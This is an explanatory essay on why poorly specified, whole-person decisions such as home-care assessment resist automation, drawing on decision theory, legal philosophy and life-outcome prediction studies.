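# Why poorly specified problems are hard for machine decision systems, with judgements about whole persons as the example

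## What makes a problem poorly specified

A problem is poorly specified when people have no agreed test of whether a proposed answer is right. Older texts call such problems "ill-defined" or "ill-structured". Many decisions that public bodies make about individuals are of this kind, such as how much help an older person should get at home or whether a child is safe with her family. Officials used to make these decisions by judgement alone. Some public bodies, including Australia's home-care programme, now give part of the work to an automated decision system. This is software, hand-written or learned from data, whose output settles or shapes a decision about a person. Such software can search for a good answer only after somebody has written down what counts as one, and for these decisions nobody has written a definition that everyone accepts.

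### Chess, tax and home care

A decision system needs inputs (the facts it works from) and an objective (the quantity its designers set it to maximize or minimize). The designers also need a way to check its answers, because otherwise they cannot tell a good version of the system from a bad one.

Machine decision systems have little trouble calculating income tax. The inputs are earnings and allowances, and the aim is to apply the published rates. Lawyers argue about what counts as income, but once that is settled, two accountants who start from the same figures will get the same answer unless one makes a mistake. In chess, the inputs are the positions of the pieces, the aim is to win, and anyone who knows the rules can see whether a king is in checkmate.

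Now take an invented applicant, Mrs Pryce, who is 82 and has asked her council in England for help at home. Seven things are true of her:

- She lives alone in a second-floor flat without a lift.
- Arthritis in both hands stops her doing up buttons or opening tins.
- She has fallen twice in the past year, once while getting out of the bath.
- She takes five medicines and misses the evening ones about once a week.
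- Her daughter lives an hour away and does the shopping on Saturdays.
- The man in the flat below listens for her footsteps each morning and comes up if he hears none. He is about to move.
- Her sister went into a residential home after an assessment like this one and died within months, so Mrs Pryce tells any official who asks that she manages perfectly well.

The council's form has boxes for the first five, but no form has one for the neighbour's listening or for the sister, although the sister's death affects how an assessor should read all Mrs Pryce's other answers.

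English law goes part of the way towards a rule for how many hours of care an adult should get. Under *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015*, an adult's needs are eligible if they arise from a physical or mental impairment or illness, if they leave the adult unable to achieve two or more outcomes on a fixed list (such as keeping clean, being appropriately clothed and using the home safely), and if the impact on the adult's wellbeing is, or is likely to be, "significant".

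Somebody had to choose the threshold of two unmet outcomes for Care Act support, although applying it resembles applying tax law. Community Care, a news outlet for social workers, reported that researchers tested three versions of the threshold with 27 local authorities on 1,865 cases, and that under one version a single unmet outcome would have been enough. The word "significant" in the eligibility test has no legal definition, and Shelter's *eligibility for care act support*, a guide from the housing charity, advises readers to give it its everyday meaning.

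Passing the threshold does not determine the number of hours either. In its *Care and support statutory guidance*, updated in July 2025, the government tells councils that there is "no set approach" and that they must consider all of the individual's circumstances. The decision is therefore a whole-person judgement, meant to take in everything relevant about someone, including things no form covers.

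### Minsky's test

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky called a problem well defined if it comes with some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues had already described a well-defined problem as one where it is possible to test mechanically whether an answer is valid.

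Minsky added that all such problems are, in one sense, trivial, because a machine given a test can try every possible answer until one passes. But this can take too long. He put the number of move choices in a complete search of chess at about $10^{120}$, and thought that a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would still take impossibly long to finish. Most of his essay therefore deals with ways to shorten the search.

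Difficulty and poor specification are therefore different things. Mathematicians may search for a proof of a theorem for a century, but once someone writes one down, others can check it line by line, so the problem was well specified all along. In Mrs Pryce's case, anybody can propose an answer in ten seconds, such as an hour every morning and half an hour every evening, but no procedure exists for showing that it is correct.

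Minsky also considered a weaker aid than a full test, called a comparator, which picks the better of any two attempts. Experienced social workers might well serve as one, since people who could never name the right number of hours can often say which of two care plans they prefer. Minsky pointed out that a comparator does not define a goal, but if its choices are transitive (whenever A beats B and B beats C, A beats C), it does define progress, and a machine can then look for the best attempt it can find in the time available. This helps anyone who wants to automate such decisions, but it still requires the social workers to be consistent and, for a public decision, to agree with one another about what makes a plan better.

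### Simon: solvers supply the structure

Herbert Simon, who had helped to build some of the first problem-solving programs, denied that there is a clean line between chess and theorems on one side and the case of Mrs Pryce on the other, as Minsky's definition suggests. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) begins with six features that people had at various times demanded of a well-structured problem. There should be a definite criterion for testing solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. A "problem space" should represent the starting point, the goal and every state between them. It should also represent the possible moves, and any knowledge the solver can acquire along the way. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation should capture the effects with complete accuracy. All of this should require only a practicable amount of computation.

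Simon then argued that the standard examples of well structured problems do not qualify. A person proving a theorem may borrow an analogy from another field, and so use knowledge that was not in the original problem space. The theorem still has its proof checker, so it can be ill structured in Simon's wide sense and remain well specified. In chess the "best move" exists in principle, but no machine of his day could compute it. Programs instead chose the move with the highest value on an approximate evaluation of the position, and that move could be far from a winning one. Chess programmers can still play the game out and see who wins, but a council has no equivalent check on Mrs Pryce's care, because there is no point at which everyone agrees on how well it went.

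Simon's best example is an architect designing a house. The architect starts with no criterion for a good design, and no list of possible structures or materials could be complete. The client mentions a number of rooms and a budget, which in Simon's account the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting. The architect then defines the problem as he works. He remembers that the house needs heating, which brings to mind a target temperature, the coldest likely night and the heat loss through the walls. For the next hour he has a well-structured problem. Simon describes the whole task as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large.

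A care assessor works in much the same way. The fall in the bathroom suggests a grab rail, and the missed tablets suggest a dispenser with an alarm. Simon acknowledged that solvers can neglect the links between subproblems, that later choices can undo requirements met earlier, and that the order of the steps shapes the result. An architect who starts with the façade ends with a different house from one who starts with the floor plan. An assessor could deal sensibly with the bath, the buttons and the tablets and still leave Mrs Pryce with nobody who would notice if she fell.

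Simon was optimistic that well-specified and poorly specified problems may differ only in how much relevant knowledge they require. If so, a machine with a large memory and a good way of retrieving from it should cope with both, without any new kind of mechanism. He knew the objection that the real work lies in giving a problem its structure, and that programs start only after people have done this. He and his collaborator Allen Newell had answered that if this were so, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem for anyone, because the solver could reuse the structure for the rest. Simon still granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem.

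### Rittel and Webber: nobody holds the answer key

The reply to the objection depends on the second task resembling the first. In the same year, Rittel and Webber, a design theorist and a city planner at Berkeley, denied this resemblance for a whole class of problems. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they called the problems of science and engineering "tame" and those of public policy "wicked", and gave ten properties of wicked problems. One is that each problem is essentially unique. However many similarities it shares with an earlier case, some further feature, such as Mrs Pryce's sister, may always turn out to matter more than all of them.

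A wicked problem also has no definitive formulation, because each way of describing it already points to a remedy. If the trouble is that Mrs Pryce falls, she needs equipment. If it is that she is alone six days a week, she needs company, and if it is the stairs, she may need a different flat. Wicked problems have no stopping rule either, unlike chess, where the rules define when the game is over. A planner stops when time, money or patience runs out, and an assessor stops when the next appointment is due.

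The most important property of these problems for automation is that their solutions are good or bad, not true or false. Rittel and Webber wrote that many people are entitled to judge the solutions, but none has the power to set rules that determine which are correct. English care policy only partly resolves this. Under the guidance, councils should start from the assumption that the individual is the best judge of her own wellbeing. That seems to make Mrs Pryce the authority, and she says she manages perfectly well. But councils should also protect people from neglect and balance a person's wellbeing against that of relatives who care for her.

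Rittel and Webber discussed optimization directly. An optimization model needs a set of possible solutions, a set of constraints and a measure of performance, and they considered constructing these the wicked part of the problem. In their view, this work is very likely more essential than searching for the solution that scores best.

Rittel and Webber were writing about freeways and school curricula, and not all of their argument applies to a single applicant. They held that every attempt at a wicked problem has effects that nobody can undo, but a council can review a care package after six weeks and add an evening visit. Their argument also doesn't imply that all answers are equally good, because a problem can have many clearly wrong answers even when there is no test for the right one. Almost everyone would think it wrong, for example, to send Mrs Pryce away with no help a month before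 her neighbour leaves.

Simon's account fits better when the system lacks knowledge. The neighbour's move is a fact, and a system with access to enough of the right conversations could in principle retrieve it when it matters. But a larger memory does not help decide how much risk of another fall to accept for the sake of Mrs Pryce's privacy, and Rittel and Webber's account fits that question better.

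### Construct, proxy and target variable

People who build decision systems have to substitute something for the missing test, and the social sciences have terms for this substitution. A construct is something one wants to know but cannot observe directly, such as need or risk of neglect. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in its place. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, for which researchers often use income as a proxy. Anyone who treats a person's measured income as her status is assuming both that income is equivalent to status and that her income was measured accurately, and either assumption can be false.

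In machine learning, the proxy usually becomes the target variable, the recorded quantity that developers train a model to predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff but may settle for applicants with the highest predicted sales figures, because sales are easier to monitor than a pleasant manner. A council might likewise use the hours of care that past applicants received as the proxy for need. The objective is then to minimise the average gap between predicted and recorded hours, which is a well-specified problem because anyone can compute the gap. But even if a model predicted the recorded hours exactly, the council would still not know whether those hours matched what the applicants needed.

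### Three gaps

Three separate gaps lie between Mrs Pryce's application and a figure that anyone could check.

In a poorly specified problem, nobody can list all the relevant facts in advance. The explanatory notes to the *Care Act 2014*, the statute behind English home care, say that the list of factors for councils to consider is not exhaustive and that other factors may affect a person's wellbeing.

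The aims have no common scale. The guidance divides wellbeing into nine areas, including dignity, protection from neglect, control over daily life and suitable accommodation. It states that there is no hierarchy among them, but that some will matter more to one person than to another. It gives a programmer no weights to put in a formula, and under the explanatory notes the weight of each factor depends on the circumstances of the case.

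The data do not determine the model. Suppose the council accepts past hours as its target variable and trains a model on thousands of old cases. Many different models may be equally accurate on cases kept back from training, yet predict different hours for Mrs Pryce.

This last gap has given the word "underspecified" a technical meaning that is easy to confuse with the poor specification discussed earlier. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance, much as many pairs of numbers satisfy $x + y = 10$. A poorly specified problem, by contrast, has no agreed test for a solution to pass. Either can occur without the other. D'Amour and colleagues argue that underspecified pipelines cause trouble even where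 the prediction task matches the purpose well. Conversely, a council could adopt the rule "one hour a day for each unmet outcome", which leaves nothing for the data to determine, and people could still disagree about whether it gives Mrs Pryce the right care.

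## Why a fixed list of facts does not capture a person's circumstances

The designers of an automated decision system choose its inputs before they know whose cases it will handle. The council's form has boxes for five of the seven facts about Mrs Pryce. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued that no form, however long, would capture a person's circumstances. More recently, social scientists have tested a related claim by giving research teams thousands of facts about each of several thousand families and asking them to predict how the families' lives would go.

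### General rules and unusual cases

A classic version of the argument is in Book V, chapter 10 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle wrote that laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case. Lawmakers therefore write for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong. He attributed these errors to the variety of human affairs, not to the law or the lawmaker. He thought a judge should decide an unusual case as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. Aristotle called this correction equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bends to fit the stone.

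Aristotle assumed that someone would notice when a case was unusual. A system with a fixed list of inputs has no one to do this unless its designers add a person. If two applicants have identical entries, they get the same number of hours, whatever else is true of them.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why more careful drafting does not solve this. His example is a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly covers an ordinary car, but people can reasonably disagree about an electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty in rules "open texture" and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts. And since they never thought about toy cars, they never decided how much quiet in the park they would give up for children's enjoyment of them.

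Hart also described a world without this difficulty, where there were only finitely many features and people knew all of them and every way they could combine. Lawmakers could then settle each case in advance. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo had imagined something similar in 1921, an ideal code with a fitting rule for every conceivable situation. In *Algorithms and adjudication*, Lucy (2023) opens his account of what enthusiasts for automated courts promise with Cardozo's remark. The law professor Frank Pasquale argues in *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that plans to replace doctors and teachers with software rest on the same assumption, because they depend on translating future situations into factors that a machine can recognize.

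Anyone who fixes a list of inputs assumes that Hart's imaginary world is close enough to the real one for the decision at hand. That assumption is reasonable for income tax but much riskier for home care.

### A daughter round the corner

The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a fact can count in favour of a decision in one case and against it in another, or not count at all. He called this holism about reasons. Even a complete list of facts would therefore not come with a fixed weight for each. In one of his examples, if something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

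Suppose that Mrs Pryce's daughter lived round the corner instead of an hour away, and that the form had a box for "close relative nearby". A tick in that box would usually reduce the hours of care the council has to provide, because a daughter who drops in each morning can do up her mother's buttons and would notice a fall. But suppose the daughter has multiple sclerosis, and Mrs Pryce, whose hands cannot open a tin, has been walking round every evening to cook for her. The same tick would then indicate more need. If the two of them have not spoken since the sister's funeral, the daughter's address makes no difference.

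A points-based checklist, which adds or subtracts a fixed number for each item ticked, will get some of these cases wrong whatever numbers its designers choose. Many machine-learning models do not have this limitation. A decision tree, for instance, is a series of yes-or-no questions in which later questions depend on earlier answers. It can subtract hours when the daughter is near and well but add them when she is near and ill. Two of Dancy's critics, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, made the equivalent point about ethics in *Principled Ethics* (2006), arguing that even if the weight of a fact varies with its context, a principle could still state how it varies.

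So holism alone does not make the problem impossible for a machine. But the tree can draw this distinction only if somebody has recorded the daughter's health and the training data contain enough people with ill daughters nearby. Each additional fact that can reverse the meaning of another must also be recorded, and it requires more training examples.

### Schauer's defence of generalization

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, defended general rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He accepted that rules get some cases wrong, as when a restaurant that bans dogs to spare its customers annoyance turns away well-behaved dogs. But he denied that anyone can judge an individual without generalizing. An assessor who meets Mrs Pryce and decides that she is hiding her difficulties is relying on beliefs about how frightened people behave,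 which the assessor has learned from other cases and which nobody has written down or checked.

Even if people generalize either way, they can still choose whether to do it in advance. Schauer argues for doing so partly because officials who may depart from a rule in unusual cases will also depart from it in cases they wrongly think are unusual. Rules also make decisions more consistent. If the council publishes its rule, Mrs Pryce can work out what she will get, and can complain if someone with the same answers gets more.

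Schauer's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks an assessor simply sees the whole person. It is less effective against Aristotle, because the assessor can revise her generalizations during the visit. If Mrs Pryce mentions her sister, the assessor can ask another question, whereas the form stays the same until somebody redesigns it. The value of this flexibility depends on how much a given list leaves out, which Schauer's argument cannot establish.

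The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024) that machine systems push decisions towards whatever is easy to count, at the expense of information that is hard to count. They compare the result to a Shakespeare play cut down to a plot summary. Databases tend to record what people did but not why. For example, the entry for Mrs Pryce's missed evening tablets would be the same whether she forgot them, could not open the bottle, or skipped them because they made her dizzy on the way to the bathroom, though each of these calls for different help.

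Solove and Matsumi do not measure the loss. One way to gauge it roughly is to collect an unusually long list of facts about people and see how well the list predicts what happens to them.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of how well life outcomes can be predicted, which a group of sociologists at Princeton organised in 2017. They used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the mothers and fathers from the child's birth onwards, and later the children and their teachers. They had also visited homes, weighed and measured the children, and tested their vocabulary. The data contained 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age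 nine.

The organisers chose six outcomes to predict when the child was fifteen: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (a survey measure of perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. They gave entrants these outcomes for half of the families and kept back the rest for scoring. The 160 teams that sent in valid predictions used many methods on the same data, so a bad result would be hard to blame on one researcher's lack of skill.

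The organisers reported accuracy as $R^2$, computed on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome in the training data. The denominator is the total squared error from ignoring all the facts and predicting that average for every family. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the average.

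The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.06 for grit, 0.05 for both eviction and job training, and 0.03 for job loss. A score of 0.19 means that the winning model's squared errors on grades were 19 per cent smaller than those from predicting the average for every child. Its typical error, the square root of the average squared error, was about 10 per cent smaller.

The organisers also built a benchmark with only four variables. Three were the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many were worse. In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Matthew Salganik, who led the project, said that he had expected far more from machine learning. He doubted that a 13,001st variable would make a big difference,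 but did not know what would happen with a million times more families.

The teams also made similar mistakes. For each outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Almost every team predicted well for some children and badly for the same few others. This suggests that the difficulty came less from the choice of technique than from the data or the children's lives.

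The scores have some limitations. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)* (2025), a paper on measuring the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, notes that $R^2$ is hard to compare between outcomes that are not equally common. Only 6 per cent of the training families had been evicted, while 21 per cent had experienced a job loss. The organisers had also removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. The task was easier than a true forecast because entrants could learn from other families' results at age fifteen, which would not be available in a true forecast.

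Sara McLanahan, who had helped to run the underlying study since the 1990s, gave two possible explanations: either luck plays a major role in people's lives, or social scientists' theories lack some important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

### Forty families

Some of the organisers interviewed 73 people in 40 families (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They deliberately included many children whose grades the best model had badly over- or underestimated. They then divided prediction error into two parts.

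Imagine sorting all children into groups so that everyone in a group has the same answer to every survey question. Their grades will still differ. The best single prediction for the whole group is its average grade, and the spread of the children around that average is the irreducible error. A model trained on limited data will not find the average exactly, and the gap between its prediction and the true average is the learning error. If $X$ stands for the recorded facts, $Y$ for the outcome and $\hat{f}$ for the model, then on average:

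$$\underbrace{E\big[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\big]}_{\text{prediction error}} = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat{f}(X)-E[Y \mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

"Irreducible" here means irreducible for a given list of facts. A better algorithm cannot touch this error, but a different list might.

One of the three sources of prediction error found in the interviews was events that happened after the facts were collected. Bella had a settled childhood, but after she was nine her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella later dropped out of school. Charles attended an online school and spent one term studying in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a prediction of 3.15. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

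Other facts could have been recorded, but no question covered them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but Lola still got to school because an elderly neighbour got her ready every morning. Her grade average was 3.75, while the prediction was 3.04. Her case is a real counterpart to that of Mrs Pryce, whose safety depends on a neighbour who is also missing from the forms.

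The survey also recorded some facts too coarsely. One question asked nine-year-olds how close they felt to their mothers, and Hennessey chose the lowest of the four answers, "not very close". She later told the interviewers that she and her mother had fought physically and that her mother had sometimes thrown her out or called the police. The model could not distinguish her answer from that of a child who had chosen it for a milder reason. It predicted 2.71 for her, and she got 1.25.

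These are explanations after the event, and people can usually find a reason for how things turned out. Lundberg and colleagues tried to limit this by having an interviewer who did not know the child's grades lead each conversation, but 40 life stories cannot establish how much of the error each source accounts for. Even so, the interviews did not produce a short list of missing questions. The neighbour mattered for Lola, while a landlord who built a gym in the basement mattered for one boy.

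Adding questions about neighbours and landlords would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error. Even if all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no questions, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. An expert might cut the list to 1,000 variables and allow only pairs of them to interact, as "daughter nearby" interacts with "daughter ill". That would still leave 500,500 quantities to estimate from the Challenge's 2,121 families.

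The more a system records about Mrs Pryce, the fewer past applicants resemble her, and the less it can learn about her case from theirs. This is a problem for Herbert Simon's hope that a system with a large enough memory would cope with poorly specified problems.

### Richer records and language models

Researchers have since tried more outcomes, far more people and newer methods. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same American study to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the selected models did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including the teenager's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). But the median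 gain over a single-variable model was only 0.01. These results come from half of the available families and only from established methods, so they don't show what newer methods could do.

A Dutch competition did include newer methods. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams could train models on government records for about four million people, covering income, education, work, housing and family ties. Others used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines two measures: the share of people who had a child whom the model identified, and the share of people the model selected who had a child. The maximum score is 1.

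The best model using the government records scored 0.59. It identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of its predictions that someone would have a child were correct. A fine-tuned language model and a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below an older method based on decision trees. Beyond about 100,000 people, extra training data hardly helped.

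The best survey model scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey group, which inflates that score, but the survey model was still ahead after the researchers adjusted for this. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child and when. A simple model using only the answer to that question scored 0.64, and most of the survey entries did not beat it. When the researchers removed the question from two of the strong models, their accuracy dropped substantially.

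This supports Solove and Matsumi up to a point, since decades of official records were a poor substitute for people's own accounts of their plans. But the model received those accounts as coded questionnaire answers, so quantification did little harm in this case. The registers lacked the information because nobody had asked the people in them about their plans.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to luck. They simulated a population in which a model is given everyone's age, partnership and intentions, leaving only chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Depending on the assumptions, the best possible score was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers. So McLanahan's two explanations may both be right for births. Chance limits the possible score, but the models scored well below that limit, and the difference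 could come from missing facts, weak methods or kinds of luck that the simulation left out.

The recent evidence is mixed. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on about 65,000 life histories, with the events written out as sentences, beat traditional models across a set of 18 tasks. But a model can outperform others and still be inaccurate. The winning register model in the Netherlands had three times the F1 score of a simple demographic baseline and still missed more than a third of the births.

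The more interesting exception uses text that no survey designer had coded. In *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025), language models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The paper cautions that the result may not carry over to today's pupils. Ability is also easier to predict from an essay than a future bereavement is, because ability shows in how someone writes. Still, the result is evidence that free text holds information that fixed survey categories lose, and that software can now extract some of it.

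Overall, the limit has moved for some traits and very little for events in people's lives.

### People as predictors

A human being would not necessarily predict better. The equation from Lundberg and colleagues applies to any way of making predictions, including an expert's hunch, and no social worker who met Bella at nine could have known that her father would die. Someone who talks to a family may find out about a neighbour, and so start with less irreducible error than a model that has only the survey. But she must judge how much the neighbour matters from experience of far fewer families than the survey covers. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a broken leg, a decisive fact that the expert knows and the formula lacks. Knowing such a fact can improve a prediction, but only direct comparisons of experts and models can show how often it does.

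Only some decisions about a person are predictions. Mrs Pryce cannot do up her buttons today, and an assessor can establish this by watching her try. Whether she will fall again within a year is a prediction, and it may well be a poor one. No forecast can settle how much privacy she should give up to make a fall less likely. The Fragile Families results are relevant only to the prediction about falling. The case against using a fixed list for the other two questions has to rest on arguments like Aristotle's and Hart's.

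How far ahead a prediction looks also matters. Participants in the Challenge had to predict outcomes six years ahead, whereas a council can review a care package after six weeks. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions over very short periods to be more accurate, although their example is one day, which is much shorter than six weeks.

Even a weak prediction can be useful when the alternative is to draw lots. If a council has two hundred applicants for ten places on a fall-prevention course, it may choose slightly better candidates by using a model with an $R^2$ of 0.05 than by chance. Using the same model to refuse Mrs Pryce a morning visit would be much harder to justify, because it gives the council almost no reason to think that her risk differs from the average.

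## Whether the aims of a decision can be put on one scale

The council has several aims for Mrs Pryce, including her privacy and her safety. Software can optimize them together only if somebody combines them into a single objective. Economists and philosophers have studied when numbers can represent preferences without changing them.

### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in the 1940s. They considered choices between gambles as well as between certain outcomes, which suits home care, where a grab rail or an extra visit only changes the odds of a fall. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list the four axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy:

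- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: her preferences never go round in a circle, which is also what Minsky required of a comparator.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and some third option C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.

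If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function $u$, which gives every outcome a number, and she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (the average of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities):

$$A \succsim B \iff E[u(A)] \ge E[u(B)]$$

Conversely, anyone whose preferences fit such a function satisfies the axioms. Only the function's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

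Continuity also suggests a way to measure utility. Suppose Mrs Pryce gives 1 to living safely in her own flat and 0 to lying injured on the bathroom floor all night. If she finds moving to a residential home exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of the first and a 20 per cent chance of the second, its utility is 0.8. Enough comparisons like this would put privacy, safety and company on one scale. But her daughter could also satisfy all four axioms and give the residential home 0.95, and the council cannot use the theorem to decide whose numbers to use.

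### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Ruth Chang denies that completeness always holds. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, reconstructs her argument, which she illustrates with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet. The argument applies equally well to care plans.

Suppose Mrs Pryce could stay in her flat with two visits a day (A) or move to a sheltered flat with a warden (B). She thinks about both at length and finds neither better. The council then offers to make each visit ten minutes longer (A+). She agrees that A+ is better than A, but she still does not find it better than B. If A and B had been equally good, the extra ten minutes would have made A+ better than B, so A and B were not equally good.

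No real-valued function fits these judgements. Suppose there were a function $u$ that gave one option a higher number than another exactly when it was better:

1. Neither A nor B is better, so $u(A) = u(B)$.
2. A+ is better than A, so $u(A^+) > u(A)$.
3. It follows that $u(A^+) > u(B)$, which means that A+ is better than B.
4. But A+ is not better than B, so there is no such function.

Options like A and B are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang instead calls them "on a par" and keeps "incommensurable" for things that share no unit of measurement. She thinks people can still compare options that are on a par and choose between them rationally.

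A large improvement to one option can settle a hard choice. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) describes someone torn between accountancy and music. An extra $500 a year from accountancy need not decide the choice, but a highly paid post as a musician might.

A choice does not become hard just because it involves different kinds of value. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, stresses that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between aims. Safety and convenience are very different aims, but preventing a likely broken hip clearly matters more than having the shopping delivered an hour earlier. So although the nine areas of wellbeing in the English guidance share no unit, that alone does not show that any two care plans are incommensurable.

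Despite this argument, a programmer could still write software that gives A the number 4, A+ the number 5 and B the number 6. These numbers match Mrs Pryce's only preference, for A+ over A, but they also rank B above both, which she never did.

### Ignorance, vagueness and sets of rankings

One reply is that either A or B is better and Mrs Pryce doesn't know which. Chang chose desserts to rule out this reply, because someone who has just tasted both is the authority on which she finds tastier. Care plans are different, because Mrs Pryce has never lived in sheltered housing and her fears about it come from what happened to her sister in a residential home. A two-week trial stay might remove her hesitation. Wang notes that a minority of philosophers think all hard choices come down to ignorance. Even if they are wrong, many of the hard choices an assessor meets probably do, and the remedy is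 to find out more.

The philosopher John Broome has defended another reply, that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. If so, there may be no fact about whether A+ is better than B, and denying that it is better, as in step 4, goes too far. This reply avoids adding a fourth relation to "better", "worse" and "equally good". But it doesn't help the programmer much, because a utility function needs a sharp boundary, and on this view no particular boundary is the correct one.

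The philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz keep the numbers but give up on having only one set of them. As Wang explains, they start from all the rankings that a reasonable person could hold. Two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second. If every permissible ranking comes from a utility function in some set $U$, then:

$$A \text{ is better than } B \iff u(A) > u(B) \text{ for every } u \in U$$

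Hájek and Rabinowicz compare these rankings to the members of a jury. All the jurors rank A+ above A, but they disagree about A+ and B, as they did about A and B. This fits the small-improvement case without contradiction. The drawback is that the jury sometimes reaches no verdict, and a council may still have to act.

### Three applicants and one place

Suppose three people apply for the last place at a day centre. An assessor scores each from 0 to 10 on danger at home, isolation and the strain on their carer, with higher scores meaning greater need. The council multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The three right-hand columns show the totals under different weights, which are listed in the order safety, isolation, carer strain.

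| Applicant | Safety | Isolation | Carer strain | Equal weights | 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5.0 | **6.6** | 3.8 |
| Y | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.0 | **6.6** |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6.0** | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Each applicant comes first under one of the sets of weights, although the facts and scores do not change. Even equal weights are not neutral, because the ranking they produce depends on the maximum mark the assessor sets for each item. If she marked isolation out of 20, the three applicants' scores for it would become 4, 16 and 12, and equal weights would put Y first instead of Z.

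The council may not need exact weights. Suppose it gives carer strain a weight of 0.2 and divides the other 0.8 between safety and isolation. Y comes first if the weight on safety is below 0.35, Z if it is between 0.35 and about 0.51, and X if it is higher. Officials who disagree over whether to give safety 0.4 or 0.5 don't need to settle the question, because Z gets the place either way.

Another method avoids weights and removes only applicants whom somebody else matches on every count and beats on at least one. The people who remain are Pareto optimal. Here this removes nobody, because X has the highest score for safety, Y for isolation and Z for carer strain. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, observe that choosing among Pareto-optimal outcomes is precisely the question of fairness, so this method leaves that question unanswered.

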